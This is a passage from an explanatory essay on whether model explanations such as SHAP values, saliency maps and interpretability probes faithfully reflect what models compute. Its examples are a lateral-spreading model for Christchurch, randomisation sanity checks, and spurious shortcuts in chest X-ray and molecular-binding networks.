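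The fully constrained additive model did best, but the table makes it look slightly better than it was. The flat-ground rule, which Kumar included as a diagnostic, covers a subset of the cases covered by the distance rule, so any model that satisfies the distance rule also satisfies the flat-ground rule. The model therefore passed two separate tests rather than three.

It failed the groundwater rule by what Kumar calls a thin margin, with a predicted chance of 50.3% at a site 3 metres from a free face. However, the solver returns a violation, not necessarily the worst one. This model's prediction never falls as slope or shaking increases, so the same site with steeper ground or stronger shaking would score at least as high.

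### A reasonable explanation of a forbidden prediction

One counterexample for the unconstrained trees has groundwater at 5.65 metres, a free face 1.21 kilometres away, a slope of 4.86% and shaking of 0.51 g. The model gives it a 91% chance of spreading, although the groundwater rule says it should predict none. SHAP divides the prediction as follows:

| Input | Value | Contribution (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
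| Distance to free face | 1.21 km | +1.67 |
| Shaking | 0.51 g | +0.61 |
| Slope | 4.86% | +0.52 |
| Groundwater depth | 5.65 m | −0.12 |

The contributions sum to 2.68 and the prediction is 2.31, so the baseline must be −0.37, or about a 41% chance of spreading. The input responsible for the violation comes last among the contributions. Kumar argues that an engineer would see a nearby free face, strong shaking and a steep slope, and find the prediction reasonable.

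SHAP is working correctly here. Kumar accepts that groundwater really does contribute −0.12, but this is far too little. If the other contributions stayed the same, groundwater would have to contribute about twenty times as much (−2.43 or lower) to bring the prediction down to 50%. A SHAP plot shows how much each input contributed but not how much it should have, so a feature that should have decided the outcome and didn't will look unimportant.

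Deep groundwater is also rare in the data, which may be why the model learned so little from it. In the 2024 dataset, only 117 of 6,505 sites had groundwater deeper than 3.7 metres.

It is less certain that an engineer would accept this explanation, because Kumar did not show it to any engineers. A free face 1.21 kilometres away is not obviously close. In the 2024 model, distance contributed more than +2 only within about 175 metres of the river, and about zero at moderate distances. An engineer who compared the contributions with the input values might well ask why distance was the main reason to expect spreading.

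The engineer might also notice the groundwater depth, since SHAP plots for single predictions usually show the input values. But rejecting the prediction because of that depth would mean checking the input and output against the groundwater rule, which doesn't require SHAP.

### How much do the violations matter?

The solver constructs its counterexamples, so no record exists of what the ground did at the 5.65-metre site, and calling the prediction wrong depends on the rule being right. Kumar chose 5 metres as a cautious limit because earlier research had found that liquefaction has negligible effects at the surface once groundwater is deeper than 3 to 4 metres. Kumar describes this limit and those in the distance rule as choices for Christchurch that engineers elsewhere would need to recalibrate.

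The exact groundwater limit makes little difference. Kumar repeated the test with seven limits from 3 to 6 metres, and the unconstrained trees broke the rule every time. The deepest groundwater in the data was at 6.05 metres, so even the strictest version of the criticism applies to almost the entire range of depths.

The distance rule is much more sensitive. Kumar compared the solver with a grid of 200 values for each input, or 1.6 billion combinations. About 33 million of these met the rule's conditions. The grid search took 184 seconds and found no violation, while the solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The violations lie between 2.500 and 2.505 kilometres from a free face, where the slope is below 0.05%. Neighbouring grid points were about 16 metres apart in distance, so the search missed this 5-metre strip.

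This shows that even a huge number of tests can't prove that a rule holds, but it is less convincing evidence that the model is dangerous. If all the violations fall within that narrow range, moving the limit out by 5 metres would remove them, and no engineer knows the safe distance that precisely. Only four sites in the data meet the rule's conditions.

One counterexample from a solver doesn't show whether the violations cover a small or large region of the input space. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem by counting the regions of a tree model's input space where a small change in some features can change the classification. A similar count for physical rules would help engineers decide which violations to worry about. Kumar also suggests restricting the search to inputs that resemble the training data.

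Satisfying the rules also proves fairly little. A model that always predicted no spreading would satisfy all four but miss every site that spread. Kumar says that the rules are necessary but not sufficient for a good model, and that a proof about the model doesn't establish anything about the ground.

Kumar also did not test the model published in 2024. Kumar's model has nearly twice as many trees and does not use elevation. Both models respond wrongly to shaking, but the groundwater violation has been shown only in Kumar's.

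### What does the lost accuracy mean?

Always predicting no spreading would be right at 58% of the sites. The unconstrained trees beat that by about 24 percentage points and the constrained trees by about 11, so the constraints removed more than half of the advantage. Kumar trained 33 variants in all. The unconstrained ones scored between 74% and 84%, and the constrained ones between 67% and 71%. (For this comparison, Kumar tested only the shaking rule, on 120 sampled profiles.)

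Kumar presents this gap as the accuracy lost by making models physically consistent. But if the rules are true, it is odd that enforcing them makes predictions so much worse. The unconstrained models must have been getting useful information that the constraints block.

Most of the loss in accuracy seems to have come from constraining shaking. In the additive model, constraining shaking alone lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 70.5%. Constraining the other three inputs as well lowered it by only another 3.3 points, to 67.2%.

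One plausible explanation is that shaking stands in for location. All the data come from one earthquake, so each place has a single value for shaking. Nobody measured that value at every site. *Influence of corrections to recorded peak ground accelerations due to liquefaction* (Upadhyaya, Green and colleagues) describes how researchers estimate it from recordings at nearby stations, accounting for how shaking correlates across space. A narrow band of shaking values may therefore correspond to particular neighbourhoods. An unconstrained tree can isolate that band and predict whatever outcome was common there. A monotone model can't give a middle band a higher risk than the bands on both sides.

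The 2024 study contains a likely example. Among training sites above 3 metres in elevation with shaking of 0.43 to 0.47 g, 77% were labelled "spreading", and these sites form a cluster on the map. The labels came from remote-sensing images, but observers on the ground had recorded minor liquefaction in the same area, with no apparent lateral movement. So the model may have learned where a labelling quirk occurs.

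Learning about neighbourhoods raises a model's test accuracy only when the test and training sites share neighbourhoods. Kumar (2025), in *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering*, gives the example of 200 soil soundings from five sites, split at random into training and test sets. Soil properties are commonly correlated over 50 to 100 metres, and a test sounding might be only 20 to 50 metres from a training one. High test accuracy would then show that the model can fill in gaps between soundings at those five sites, but not that it would work at a new site.

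The choice of test points can change a model's score considerably. In a landslide example from *mlr3spatiotempcv* (2021), a paper on software for spatial testing, a model's AUC was 0.76 when the test points were chosen at random and 0.64 when they came from separate areas. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. None of the lateral-spreading studies reports a test on whole neighbourhoods left out of training, so the size of the effect in Christchurch is unknown.

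Separating the areas can also make a test too hard. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) reports that random splits often overestimate a map's accuracy, but that in simulations spatial splits underestimated it unless the sampled sites were strongly clustered. The right test depends on where people will use the model. Knowing which neighbourhoods spread in 2011 helps to fill in a map of that earthquake but doesn't help to predict damage in another city.

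Shaking may also stand in for soil type. The shaking rule describes what happens when the same ground shakes harder, but the model compares different sites. If the hardest-shaken sites happened to have firmer soil, the best prediction without soil data could fall as shaking rises. That prediction would be accurate in Christchurch but misleading in places where the hardest-shaken sites don't have firmer soil.

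Hsiao, Rathje and Kumar (2025), in *Investigating the Effect of CPT in Lateral Spreading Prediction Using Explainable AI*, added detailed soil profiles to a model of the same earthquake, which raised accuracy from 79% to 83%. Elevation, shaking, groundwater and distance remained the four most important inputs, so missing soil data is probably not the full explanation. But the soil information was spread over 20 inputs, which makes each of them look less important than the soil as a whole.

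The shaking estimates may also be wrong. Upadhyaya and colleagues examined four recording stations where the soil had liquefied, producing late spikes in the recordings that were stronger than the earlier shaking. Correcting for these spikes lowered the peak at one station from 0.67 g to 0.32 g. It also lowered the estimated shaking from 0.531 to 0.334 g at a site 400 metres away that showed no liquefaction at the surface. Across 416 nearby sites, a standard liquefaction index made 270 accurate predictions with the correction, up from 141 without it.

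Uncorrected values like these would make it look as if very strong shaking had left the ground undisturbed. The lateral-spreading papers don't examine whether their data contain such values. If the data do, the same errors are in the test data, and a model that responds correctly to shaking would score lower on accuracy there.

However, removing terms that experts reject sometimes makes a model perform worse on new data. Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026), in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, trained an additive model to imitate a more complex controller for an offshore wind farm. They then removed or replaced terms that experts could not justify, including one that could make the farm persist in the direction of its forecast error, whatever the grid needed. The model's share of reproduced variation in the controller's actions fell from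 0.61 to 0.57. The full model had cut the cost of deviating from the farm's schedule by about 89%, compared with about 80% for the expert version. The test data came from the six months after the training period, so the rejected terms had been useful on new data, at least in those months.

### Editing the curves by hand

Researchers can correct a model after training instead of constraining it during training. Additive models make this fairly easy because researchers can change each curve separately. In satellite meteorology, *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) describes editing such a model to change which combinations of inputs count as an overshooting top, a dome of cloud that rises above the rest of a thunderstorm.

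Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, did this for Christchurch, using five inputs. In their original model, groundwater shallower than 0.7 metres lowered the predicted risk of lateral spreading, the opposite of what engineers expect. Only 21 training sites had groundwater that shallow, and just two of them had spread.

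The researchers marked the parts of the groundwater and shaking curves that they trusted and fitted a smooth curve to each that could only rise or only fall. For distance, they used a step, because a riverbank is either close enough to matter or not. From these new curves they built replacements for the surfaces that combine the inputs, and used them wherever the original surface differed from the replacement by more than 40% of its range.

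Test accuracy fell from 79.9% to 75.0%. The edits corrected 56 predictions but introduced 109 errors, 78 of which were false predictions of spreading.

The edits did not change the effect of elevation because its physical role is unclear, so the edited model kept the original's most influential term, the joint effect of elevation and shaking. The edited model could therefore still respond wrongly to shaking at some elevations, and Hsiao and colleagues do not report a formal check for this. Elevation and shaking together may also identify a neighbourhood quite well, which could be one reason that editing reduced accuracy less than Kumar's constraints did.

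Site 2639 is 90 metres from the river and was shaken at 0.52 g, but it did not spread. The original model predicted this correctly, mainly because the combination of distance and shaking contributed −3.7, which makes no physical sense. In the edited model, the same combination contributed +3.2, and the prediction was wrong. Hsiao and colleagues nevertheless say the edited model's "reasoning aligns with domain knowledge, improving interpretability and trust". They suggest that something missing from the inputs, such as soil type, kept the site in place.

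They may be right, and the edited model may do better than the original in a different earthquake, but its SHAP plot isn't evidence of that. The plot now shows risk rising with shaking because the researchers drew the curve that way, and it would look much the same if the edits had made the model worse everywhere.

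## Can an explanation look right without reflecting the model?

SHAP described Kumar's model correctly, but an engineer could still have drawn the wrong conclusion from the plot. An explanation can also misrepresent what the model computes. For example, some popular heatmaps barely change when researchers replace a model's learned parameters with random numbers.

### Destroying the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of whether an explanation reflects the model. The first randomises the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers reset the weights of Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, in 17 stages, starting nearest the output, until nothing it had learned remained. After each stage they ran the same explanation method on the same photograph. The resulting map should change a great deal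 if it reflects what the network has learned.

In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on the shuffled data. It memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. Its explanations should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. If an explanation of a CT scan stayed the same after the network was retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not show how scans relate to diagnoses.

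The methods behaved very differently when the weights were random:

| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how strongly the output responds to each pixel | Map changes substantially |
| GradCAM | Uses the network's last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map | Map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Computes a gradient but discards negative signals on the way back through the network | Almost no change |
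| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the previous two maps | Almost no change |
| Integrated gradients | Multiplies each pixel's distance from the baseline by an average gradient | Signs change, but the object stays visible |

Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights in stages, and a bird in one photograph was still recognisable in the integrated gradients heatmap after several stages. The correlation between the scores before and after randomisation fell to about zero almost at once if the researchers kept the plus and minus signs, but people looking at a heatmap mostly notice the bird. The researchers thought an analyst could easily mistake a map from a network trained on shuffled labels for a legitimate one.

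The bird is still visible in the map because much of the map comes from the photograph. If the baseline for integrated gradients is an all-black image, a black pixel gets a score of zero from any model. So in a picture of a white digit on a black background, only the digit can get a nonzero score.

Edges survive for a different reason. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. The filter responses, and therefore the gradient, hardly vary within a uniform area but change at an edge, so even one layer with a random filter will trace outlines. Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that involves no model.

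### What the critics dispute

Two of the inventors of integrated gradients replied that their method passes if the comparison keeps the signs. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object more broadly that the choice of task can make a good method fail. A standard test image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and if a random network responds to anything, it will respond to the digit too. The two maps can then be similar because both are accurate.

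Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which only part of the image matters. One task paired photographs of two kinds of object, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first kind determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for a network trained to about 77% accuracy, but highlighted both pictures for an untrained network. So guided backpropagation does depend on the model, at least on this task.

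In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found problems with the test. Maps score higher the more they change when the model is randomised, so a method that returned fresh random noise every time would score extremely well. Randomising from the output downwards also leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, and a faithful map should show the lake as dark both before and after the later layers are randomised.

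Strong signals also tend to stay strong when weights are random. Suppose one group of neurons is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and random weights give the more active group a positive total. By a theorem in the paper, the less active group's total will exceed that total only about 3% of the time.

Binder and colleagues also covered the most highlighted patches of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation did much better on this test than gradients or integrated gradients, the reverse of its result under randomisation. They acknowledge that this test is imperfect too, because blurred patches make unnatural images. They advise using randomisation only to check whether the weights affect the map at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

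The critics defend particular methods, but none of them defends an explanation that ignores the model. Their defense doesn't help someone who wants to validate a model by looking at the map. If trained and random networks both produce a map of the digit, the method may work correctly, but the map is still no evidence that the trained network has learned to read digits. The same problem arises whenever the thing an expert hopes to see highlighted is almost the only thing in the image.

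### When SHAP credits a feature that made no difference

SHAP works from the model's outputs, so it can't ignore the model in the way an edge detector does. But a correctly computed SHAP value can still misrepresent what decided a prediction. Take an invented model that uses only distance to a river and soil type, and suppose that all four kinds of site are equally common:

| | Loose soil | Dense soil |
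|---|---|---|
| Near the river | 50 | 50 |
| Far from the river | 60 | 20 |

A site near the river scores 50 whatever its soil. For such a site with loose soil, the explanation starts from the average of the four scores, 45. If distance is added first, the expected score rises from 45 to 50, and adding soil doesn't change it. If soil is added first, the expected score rises from 45 to 55, and adding distance lowers it to 50. Averaging over the two orders gives distance 0 and soil +5.

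So SHAP gives all the credit to the soil, although changing the soil would leave the score at 50. The plot would still look sensible to engineers, because they expect loose soil to raise the risk.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove a general version of this in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some set of features that guarantees the prediction and contains nothing superfluous. In the example, being near the river guarantees the prediction by itself, so distance is relevant and soil is not. Their theorem covers models with yes-or-no outputs. For any even number of features from four upwards, there is a model and an input for which an irrelevant feature has a non-zero SHAP value and a relevant one has a value of exactly zero. An earlier paper, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), also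 considers a milder failure, in which an irrelevant feature ranks above a relevant one.

A defender of SHAP can reject this definition of relevance. Learning that a site has loose soil raises the score one should expect from this model, and SHAP measures changes of that kind. On this view, +5 is correct, but it doesn't show what the model would do if the soil at this site were different. The theorem also proves only that such models exist, not that training often produces them. However, the example requires only a feature that matters in some places and not in others, and such features are not unusual in earth science.

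### When attribution is no better than guessing

An engineer may have a simpler question, such as whether the predicted risk would rise if the shaking were slightly stronger. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can't reliably answer it. The family consists of methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, each feature gets the score its own curve would get alone.

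Completeness is enough to cause trouble in a model with one input. Here are two invented models that use only shaking, with the five levels equally common:

| Shaking | 0.35 g | 0.40 g | 0.45 g | 0.50 g | 0.55 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 40 | 60 | 65 | 65 |
| Model B | 65 | 65 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

Both models average 50 and score 60 at 0.45 g, so shaking has a SHAP value of +10 there in both, even though model A's score is rising with shaking at that point and model B's is falling. The same problem can arise in models with more inputs, because SHAP values are linear and either curve could be one term in a larger sum.

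The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that some of the baseline data lie outside that range. It also requires a model class flexible enough to vary freely away from the input, as neural networks of reasonable size can. Linear models are not flexible enough, and attribution methods usually describe them correctly. For more flexible classes, any rule that infers the model's local behaviour from the attribution alone does no better than random guessing in the worst case.

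Worst cases may be rare, as with the theorem by Günther and colleagues, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average performance. They analyzed a family of polynomial models mathematically and ran experiments on eight standard datasets, and found that the methods can fail by this measure too.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival. A value near zero doesn't generally mean that, and a positive value doesn't generally mean that increasing the feature will increase the output.

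One reply is that engineers rarely rely on a single SHAP value. Plotting the values at all five levels of shaking would distinguish the two models, and Hsiao and colleagues noticed the wrong response to strong shaking in a plot of this kind. The plot works cleanly here because shaking doesn't interact with the other inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues propose the more direct remedy of running the model repeatedly with changed inputs. Two runs, at 0.40 and 0.50 g, would be enough to tell these models apart.

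Correlated features also make it difficult to produce one feature ranking for a whole modelling task. If elevation and groundwater depth are correlated, one model may rely mainly on elevation and another, equally accurate, mainly on groundwater depth. Any single ranking that puts one feature above the other will then be wrong about one of the models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) states this as a theorem and gives a computer-checked proof. Analysts can avoid the problem by not ranking the two features against each other.

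People can also deliberately engineer explanations to look acceptable, as several studies that Günther and colleagues cite have shown.

### Random networks in newer methods

Researchers who study language models often examine the network's internal activity instead of scoring its inputs. Many use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each internal state as a combination of a few patterns from a very long list. Another language model then reads passages in which a pattern is active and writes a description of it. The researchers score the description by testing whether a language model can use it to recognise where the pattern is active.

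*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It compared the trained models with copies whose weights were random, scoring 100 patterns from each autoencoder. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the gap was wider in the smallest.

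One pattern from a mostly random network shows how an explanation can look right without reflecting the model. The pattern's description mentioned tasks, responsibilities and jobs, often in a professional context. The pattern was most active on the word "tasks", in passages about earning cryptocurrency and about the work of mitochondria. Random weights still respond to the same word fairly consistently, so the autoencoder can find patterns in those responses. Heap and colleagues removed this consistency in a control by feeding in fresh noise each time a word appeared, and the scores fell to about chance.

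Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the networks when they measured how widely each pattern's activity was spread over different words. In the trained models, patterns in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the random networks they stayed tied to one or a few. So training had added something that the usual score didn't show. They don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models, and they allow that the descriptions may be faithful to the very simple computation that a random network performs.

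*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes routinely using random networks for comparison. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

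The paper's own experiments use probes, which are simple models that predict a property from a network's internal activity. On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted whether the sentence was positive or negative much better than guessing. But no layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from 100 copies of BERT with random weights in the same analysis. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only the trained model's middle layers were distinguishable from the random copies.

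The test is simple to calculate. If $k$ of $B$ random networks do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

Twenty random networks are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05 if none of them matches the trained one. A higher p-value doesn't show that the trained network lacks the property. In the sentiment experiment, BERT's advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers but never became significant.

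In a third experiment, probes on a small Pythia model predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. A probe on the model's input word vectors accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and a probe on those vectors after they had passed through random layers still accounted for about 38%. Probes on the trained layers did better than those on the random layers, clearly so by the last layer, but much of the geographic information was already in the input vectors.

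Tests with random networks can't expose every misleading explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network with two internal parts, A and B, that both copy the input. The output is on if either part is on. A researcher who switches off B finds that A reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and may report A as the mechanism. Another researcher could switch off A and report B. Each explanation looks complete but leaves out half of the network. Forcing each part on while the input is off would show that both affect the output.

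### Agreement from a destroyed model

If an explanation method highlights the features an expert expects just as often when the network's weights are random as when it is trained (a likelihood ratio of 1), agreement is no evidence that the trained model has learned anything, however close the match. This can vary by task for the same method, so the comparison has to use the same architecture and the same kind of data as the model in question.

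Agreement with an expert's expectations also cannot establish that a saliency map is faithful to the model. Oh and Jin point out that comparing an explanation with outside annotations tests the explanation's faithfulness only if the model already tracks the phenomenon. If a chest X-ray model is bad, a faithful map of it may miss the area that a radiologist outlined, while a map that merely traces edges in the image may cover that area.

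Passing the randomisation tests is only a minimal requirement for an explanation method, because nobody proposes to use a network with random weights. The more likely danger is a network that has learned a great deal, some of it wrong.

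## Can explanations hide or confirm a spurious feature?

A spurious feature is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the available data but has no stable connection to the phenomenon being predicted, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. A model that relies on such a feature is using a shortcut. Even a faithful explanation can hide the shortcut or make it look like the relationship an expert expected.

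### The right pixels but the wrong property

As in the fatty-liver example, a heatmap shows which pixels affected the output, but not which property of those pixels mattered. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) compares two face classifiers, one for big noses and one for pointy noses. Three attribution methods highlighted the nose for both, and the maps were too similar to tell the classifiers apart. Yet changes to a face that raised one classifier's score tended to lower the other's.

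Part of the reason is that a network detects many features internally, often in the same part of an image. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) notes that methods that pass scores back through the network add together the maps for all these features, so the result doesn't show the role of each one. The paper proposes computing separate maps for chosen internal features. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) instead pairs a heatmap with a second image, altered to activate one internal feature more strongly. In one example, the altered image showed clearly that the feature was wires.

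*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) describes a case with practical consequences in factory inspection. The model flags a photograph of a product as defective if it differs too much, pixel by pixel, from photographs of good products. On five kinds of product, including bottles and pills, it had an average F1 score of 0.92, where 1 means no missed defects and no false alarms. The heatmaps mostly highlighted the actual defects, with some weight on the background, so an engineer would have had little reason to object to the model.

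The researchers then divided the same scores by spatial frequency as well as by pixel. Low frequencies are gradual changes across a picture, and high frequencies are fine detail. The weight on the background came mostly from high frequencies, which had nothing to do with defects. To test whether this mattered, the researchers shrank the photographs with better software, which smooths out some of the fine detail. The F1 score fell to 0.80, and the share of defects the model missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the model's input, so that it could no longer use fine detail, brought the score back up to 0.93.

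Heatmaps may also make people less likely to think of properties with no particular location. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw heatmaps mentioned legs, tails and bellies as important to a classifier more often than those who saw none, and mentioned colour and background less often.

### Dividing credit between inputs that go together

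Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Suppose half the patients in a dataset are ill. Every ill patient has cloudy lungs and a certain tag on their X-ray, and no healthy patient has either. Suppose also that a model ignores the lungs and outputs 100 if the tag is present and 0 if it isn't. The baseline is the model's average output, 50, so for an ill patient SHAP has 50 points to divide between the lungs and the tag.

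The split of the 50 points between the tag and the cloudy lungs depends on how the method fills in missing features. The common version draws their values from the whole dataset, so learning that the lungs are cloudy doesn't change the expected output, and the tag gets all 50 points. Another version draws them only from patients who match the features already known. Cloudy lungs then imply the tag, so whichever feature is revealed first gets all 50 points, and each averages 25 over the two orders.

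The same calculation for two other models gives:

| What the model uses | Drawing from all patients | Drawing from matching patients |
|---|---|---|
| Tag only | Lungs 0, tag +50 | Lungs +25, tag +25 |
| Lungs only | Lungs +50, tag 0 | Lungs +25, tag +25 |
| Average of the two | Lungs +25, tag +25 | Lungs +25, tag +25 |

A doctor reading an explanation computed with matching patients would see the lungs get half the credit in a model that ignores them. The common version describes all three models correctly, but it has to run them on combinations that never occur in the data, such as clear lungs with a tag. Models can behave strangely on such combinations, and the explanation will include that behaviour.

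Spreading credit over many inputs, as with the soil measurements at Christchurch, can also hide a shortcut. Suppose cloudy lungs contribute +20 to a prediction, and ten other inputs that partly reveal which hospital took the X-ray contribute +3 each. Together, the hospital clues contribute +30, but cloudy lungs rank first.

### When the shortcut lies inside the expected region

Sometimes a spurious feature is in the same place as the real one. For example, a wire from a heart monitor may cross the lungs in a chest X-ray. The wire may help a model recognise very ill patients, but it isn't a sign of any particular disease.

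*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* compared two kinds of heatmap for correct positive predictions. GradCAM's coarse maps consistently highlighted relevant regions such as the lower lungs. A finer gradient map highlighted similar regions, but also monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations, which the paper describes as possible shortcuts. On a coarse map, a wire across the lung would be hard to distinguish from the lung behind it.

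Measuring the overlap doesn't solve this problem. One common measure is whether the most highlighted pixel falls inside the region an expert outlined, and another is the fraction of the total highlighting that falls inside it. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) points out that both measure agreement with the outline, not how much the model's output depends on what is inside it. The paper's case study uses a brain tumour dataset in which earlier work had predicted tumour type from information outside the tumour.

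Some researchers nevertheless treat highlights in the right location as enough to validate a model. *A Deep Learning Framework Integrating the Spectral and Spatial Features* says that a saliency map "validates its reliability" because the highlighted regions of chest X-rays lie in and around the lungs. *Automated interictal epileptic spike detection from simple and noisy annotations* (2025) describes a network for detecting signs of epilepsy in recordings of the brain's magnetic field. Its maps highlighted peaks that appear on neighbouring channels, as clinicians would expect, and the paper concludes that the model "learned correct features".

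But the maps also highlighted spike-like patterns when the network was wrong. This suggests that the network responds to roughly the right shape, but it doesn't show that the network has learned what distinguishes a real epileptic spike from something that looks like one, which is the hard part of the task.

### Molecules with a known rule

Researchers can more easily tell whether a model has learned the right rule if they wrote the rule themselves. McCloskey, Taly and colleagues did this for molecules that bind to proteins, as many drugs do, in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018). They invented 16 rules, each based on the presence or absence of up to four common groups of atoms. One rule was that a molecule binds if it contains a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl ring. They used these rules to label real molecules from a database.

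The researchers also tried to remove easy shortcuts by balancing the dataset. For a rule involving three groups, it contained 1,200 molecules for each of the eight combinations of groups present or absent. They set aside about a tenth of the molecules for testing, trained two types of neural network on the rest, and used integrated gradients to score every atom.

To compare these scores with the rule, they introduced the attribution AUC. For groups that must be present, this is the probability that a random atom from those groups scores higher than a random atom outside them. For groups that must be absent, they reversed the signs of the scores first. As with any AUC, 0.5 is chance. These are four of the rules:

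| Molecule binds if it has | Graph convolution: test AUC | Graph convolution: attribution AUC | Message passing: test AUC | Message passing: attribution AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naphthalene | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 0.77 | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| Primary amine, ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Unbranched alkane, primary amine and carbonyl, but no ether | 0.996 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

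The graph convolution networks had a test AUC of at least 0.992 for every rule, so their predictions showed no sign of a problem. Even with an attribution AUC of 0.7, the right atoms usually outrank the wrong ones, so a chemist looking at a few heatmaps might well have found them reasonable.

A low attribution AUC could mean that the network had learned another rule or that the explanation was wrong. To find out which, McCloskey and colleagues altered the atoms that the heatmaps had unexpectedly highlighted. One molecule satisfied the amine, ether and phenyl rule, and the network gave it a 0.97 probability of binding. The researchers changed some highlighted atoms that had no role in the rule and moved the amine one carbon farther from them. The new molecule still satisfied the rule, but its predicted probability of binding fell to 0.20. The researchers found at least one such failure for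 every rule whose attribution AUC was not high.

The test molecules hadn't revealed this because they came from the same database as the training molecules. In that database, other fragments tended to appear with the groups in the rule, even after the researchers had balanced those groups.

Altering the molecules was important because integrated gradients can highlight the wrong atoms even when the network is right. In one example from *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark of molecular networks with known workings, a carbon atom outside the true pattern gets more credit than two atoms inside it. The network classifies the molecule correctly with or without this carbon. The false credit comes from a spike in the gradient partway between the baseline and the real molecule.

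McCloskey and colleagues also tried a hypothesis about a real protein, ADRB2. Their rule required a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain attached to a charged nitrogen group. It labelled 934 molecules as binding and 14,290 as not binding. The network had a perfect test AUC of 1.0, but its attribution AUC was only 0.11. The heatmaps consistently highlighted just the nitrogen group. (The pattern has nine atoms. If the nitrogen outranked every atom outside the pattern and the other eight ranked below all of them, the attribution AUC would be 1/9, or 0.11.)

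The researchers then changed a molecule slightly so that it no longer satisfied the rule. The network's predicted probability of binding fell only from 0.999 to 0.995. This shows how a shortcut can look like domain knowledge. The nitrogen group is part of the expected pattern, so a chemist who saw it highlighted could easily have taken that as confirmation. The labels came from a hypothesis, so the result doesn't show which molecules really bind to ADRB2.

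### The letter on the X-ray

Nobody has a complete written rule for what COVID-19 looks like on a chest X-ray. Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported neural networks that detected the disease accurately from these images. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way and examined what the networks had learned.

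The 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital, and the 408 with COVID-19 were ones that other researchers had collected from scientific publications and websites. Any systematic difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering, therefore predicted the diagnosis.

The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the first dataset, although all the Spanish images came from one region. Simpler models had the same problem, and it remained when a Spanish X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

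The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as a radiologist would hope. They also frequently highlighted the laterality marker, a letter that identifies the patient's left or right side. Some highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. In one positive image, the strongest highlights were in the bottom corners.

To test whether the marker really mattered, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. For comparison, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size:

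| Change | Effect on log-odds of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Put the negative image's marker on the positive image | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Put the positive image's marker on the negative image | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |

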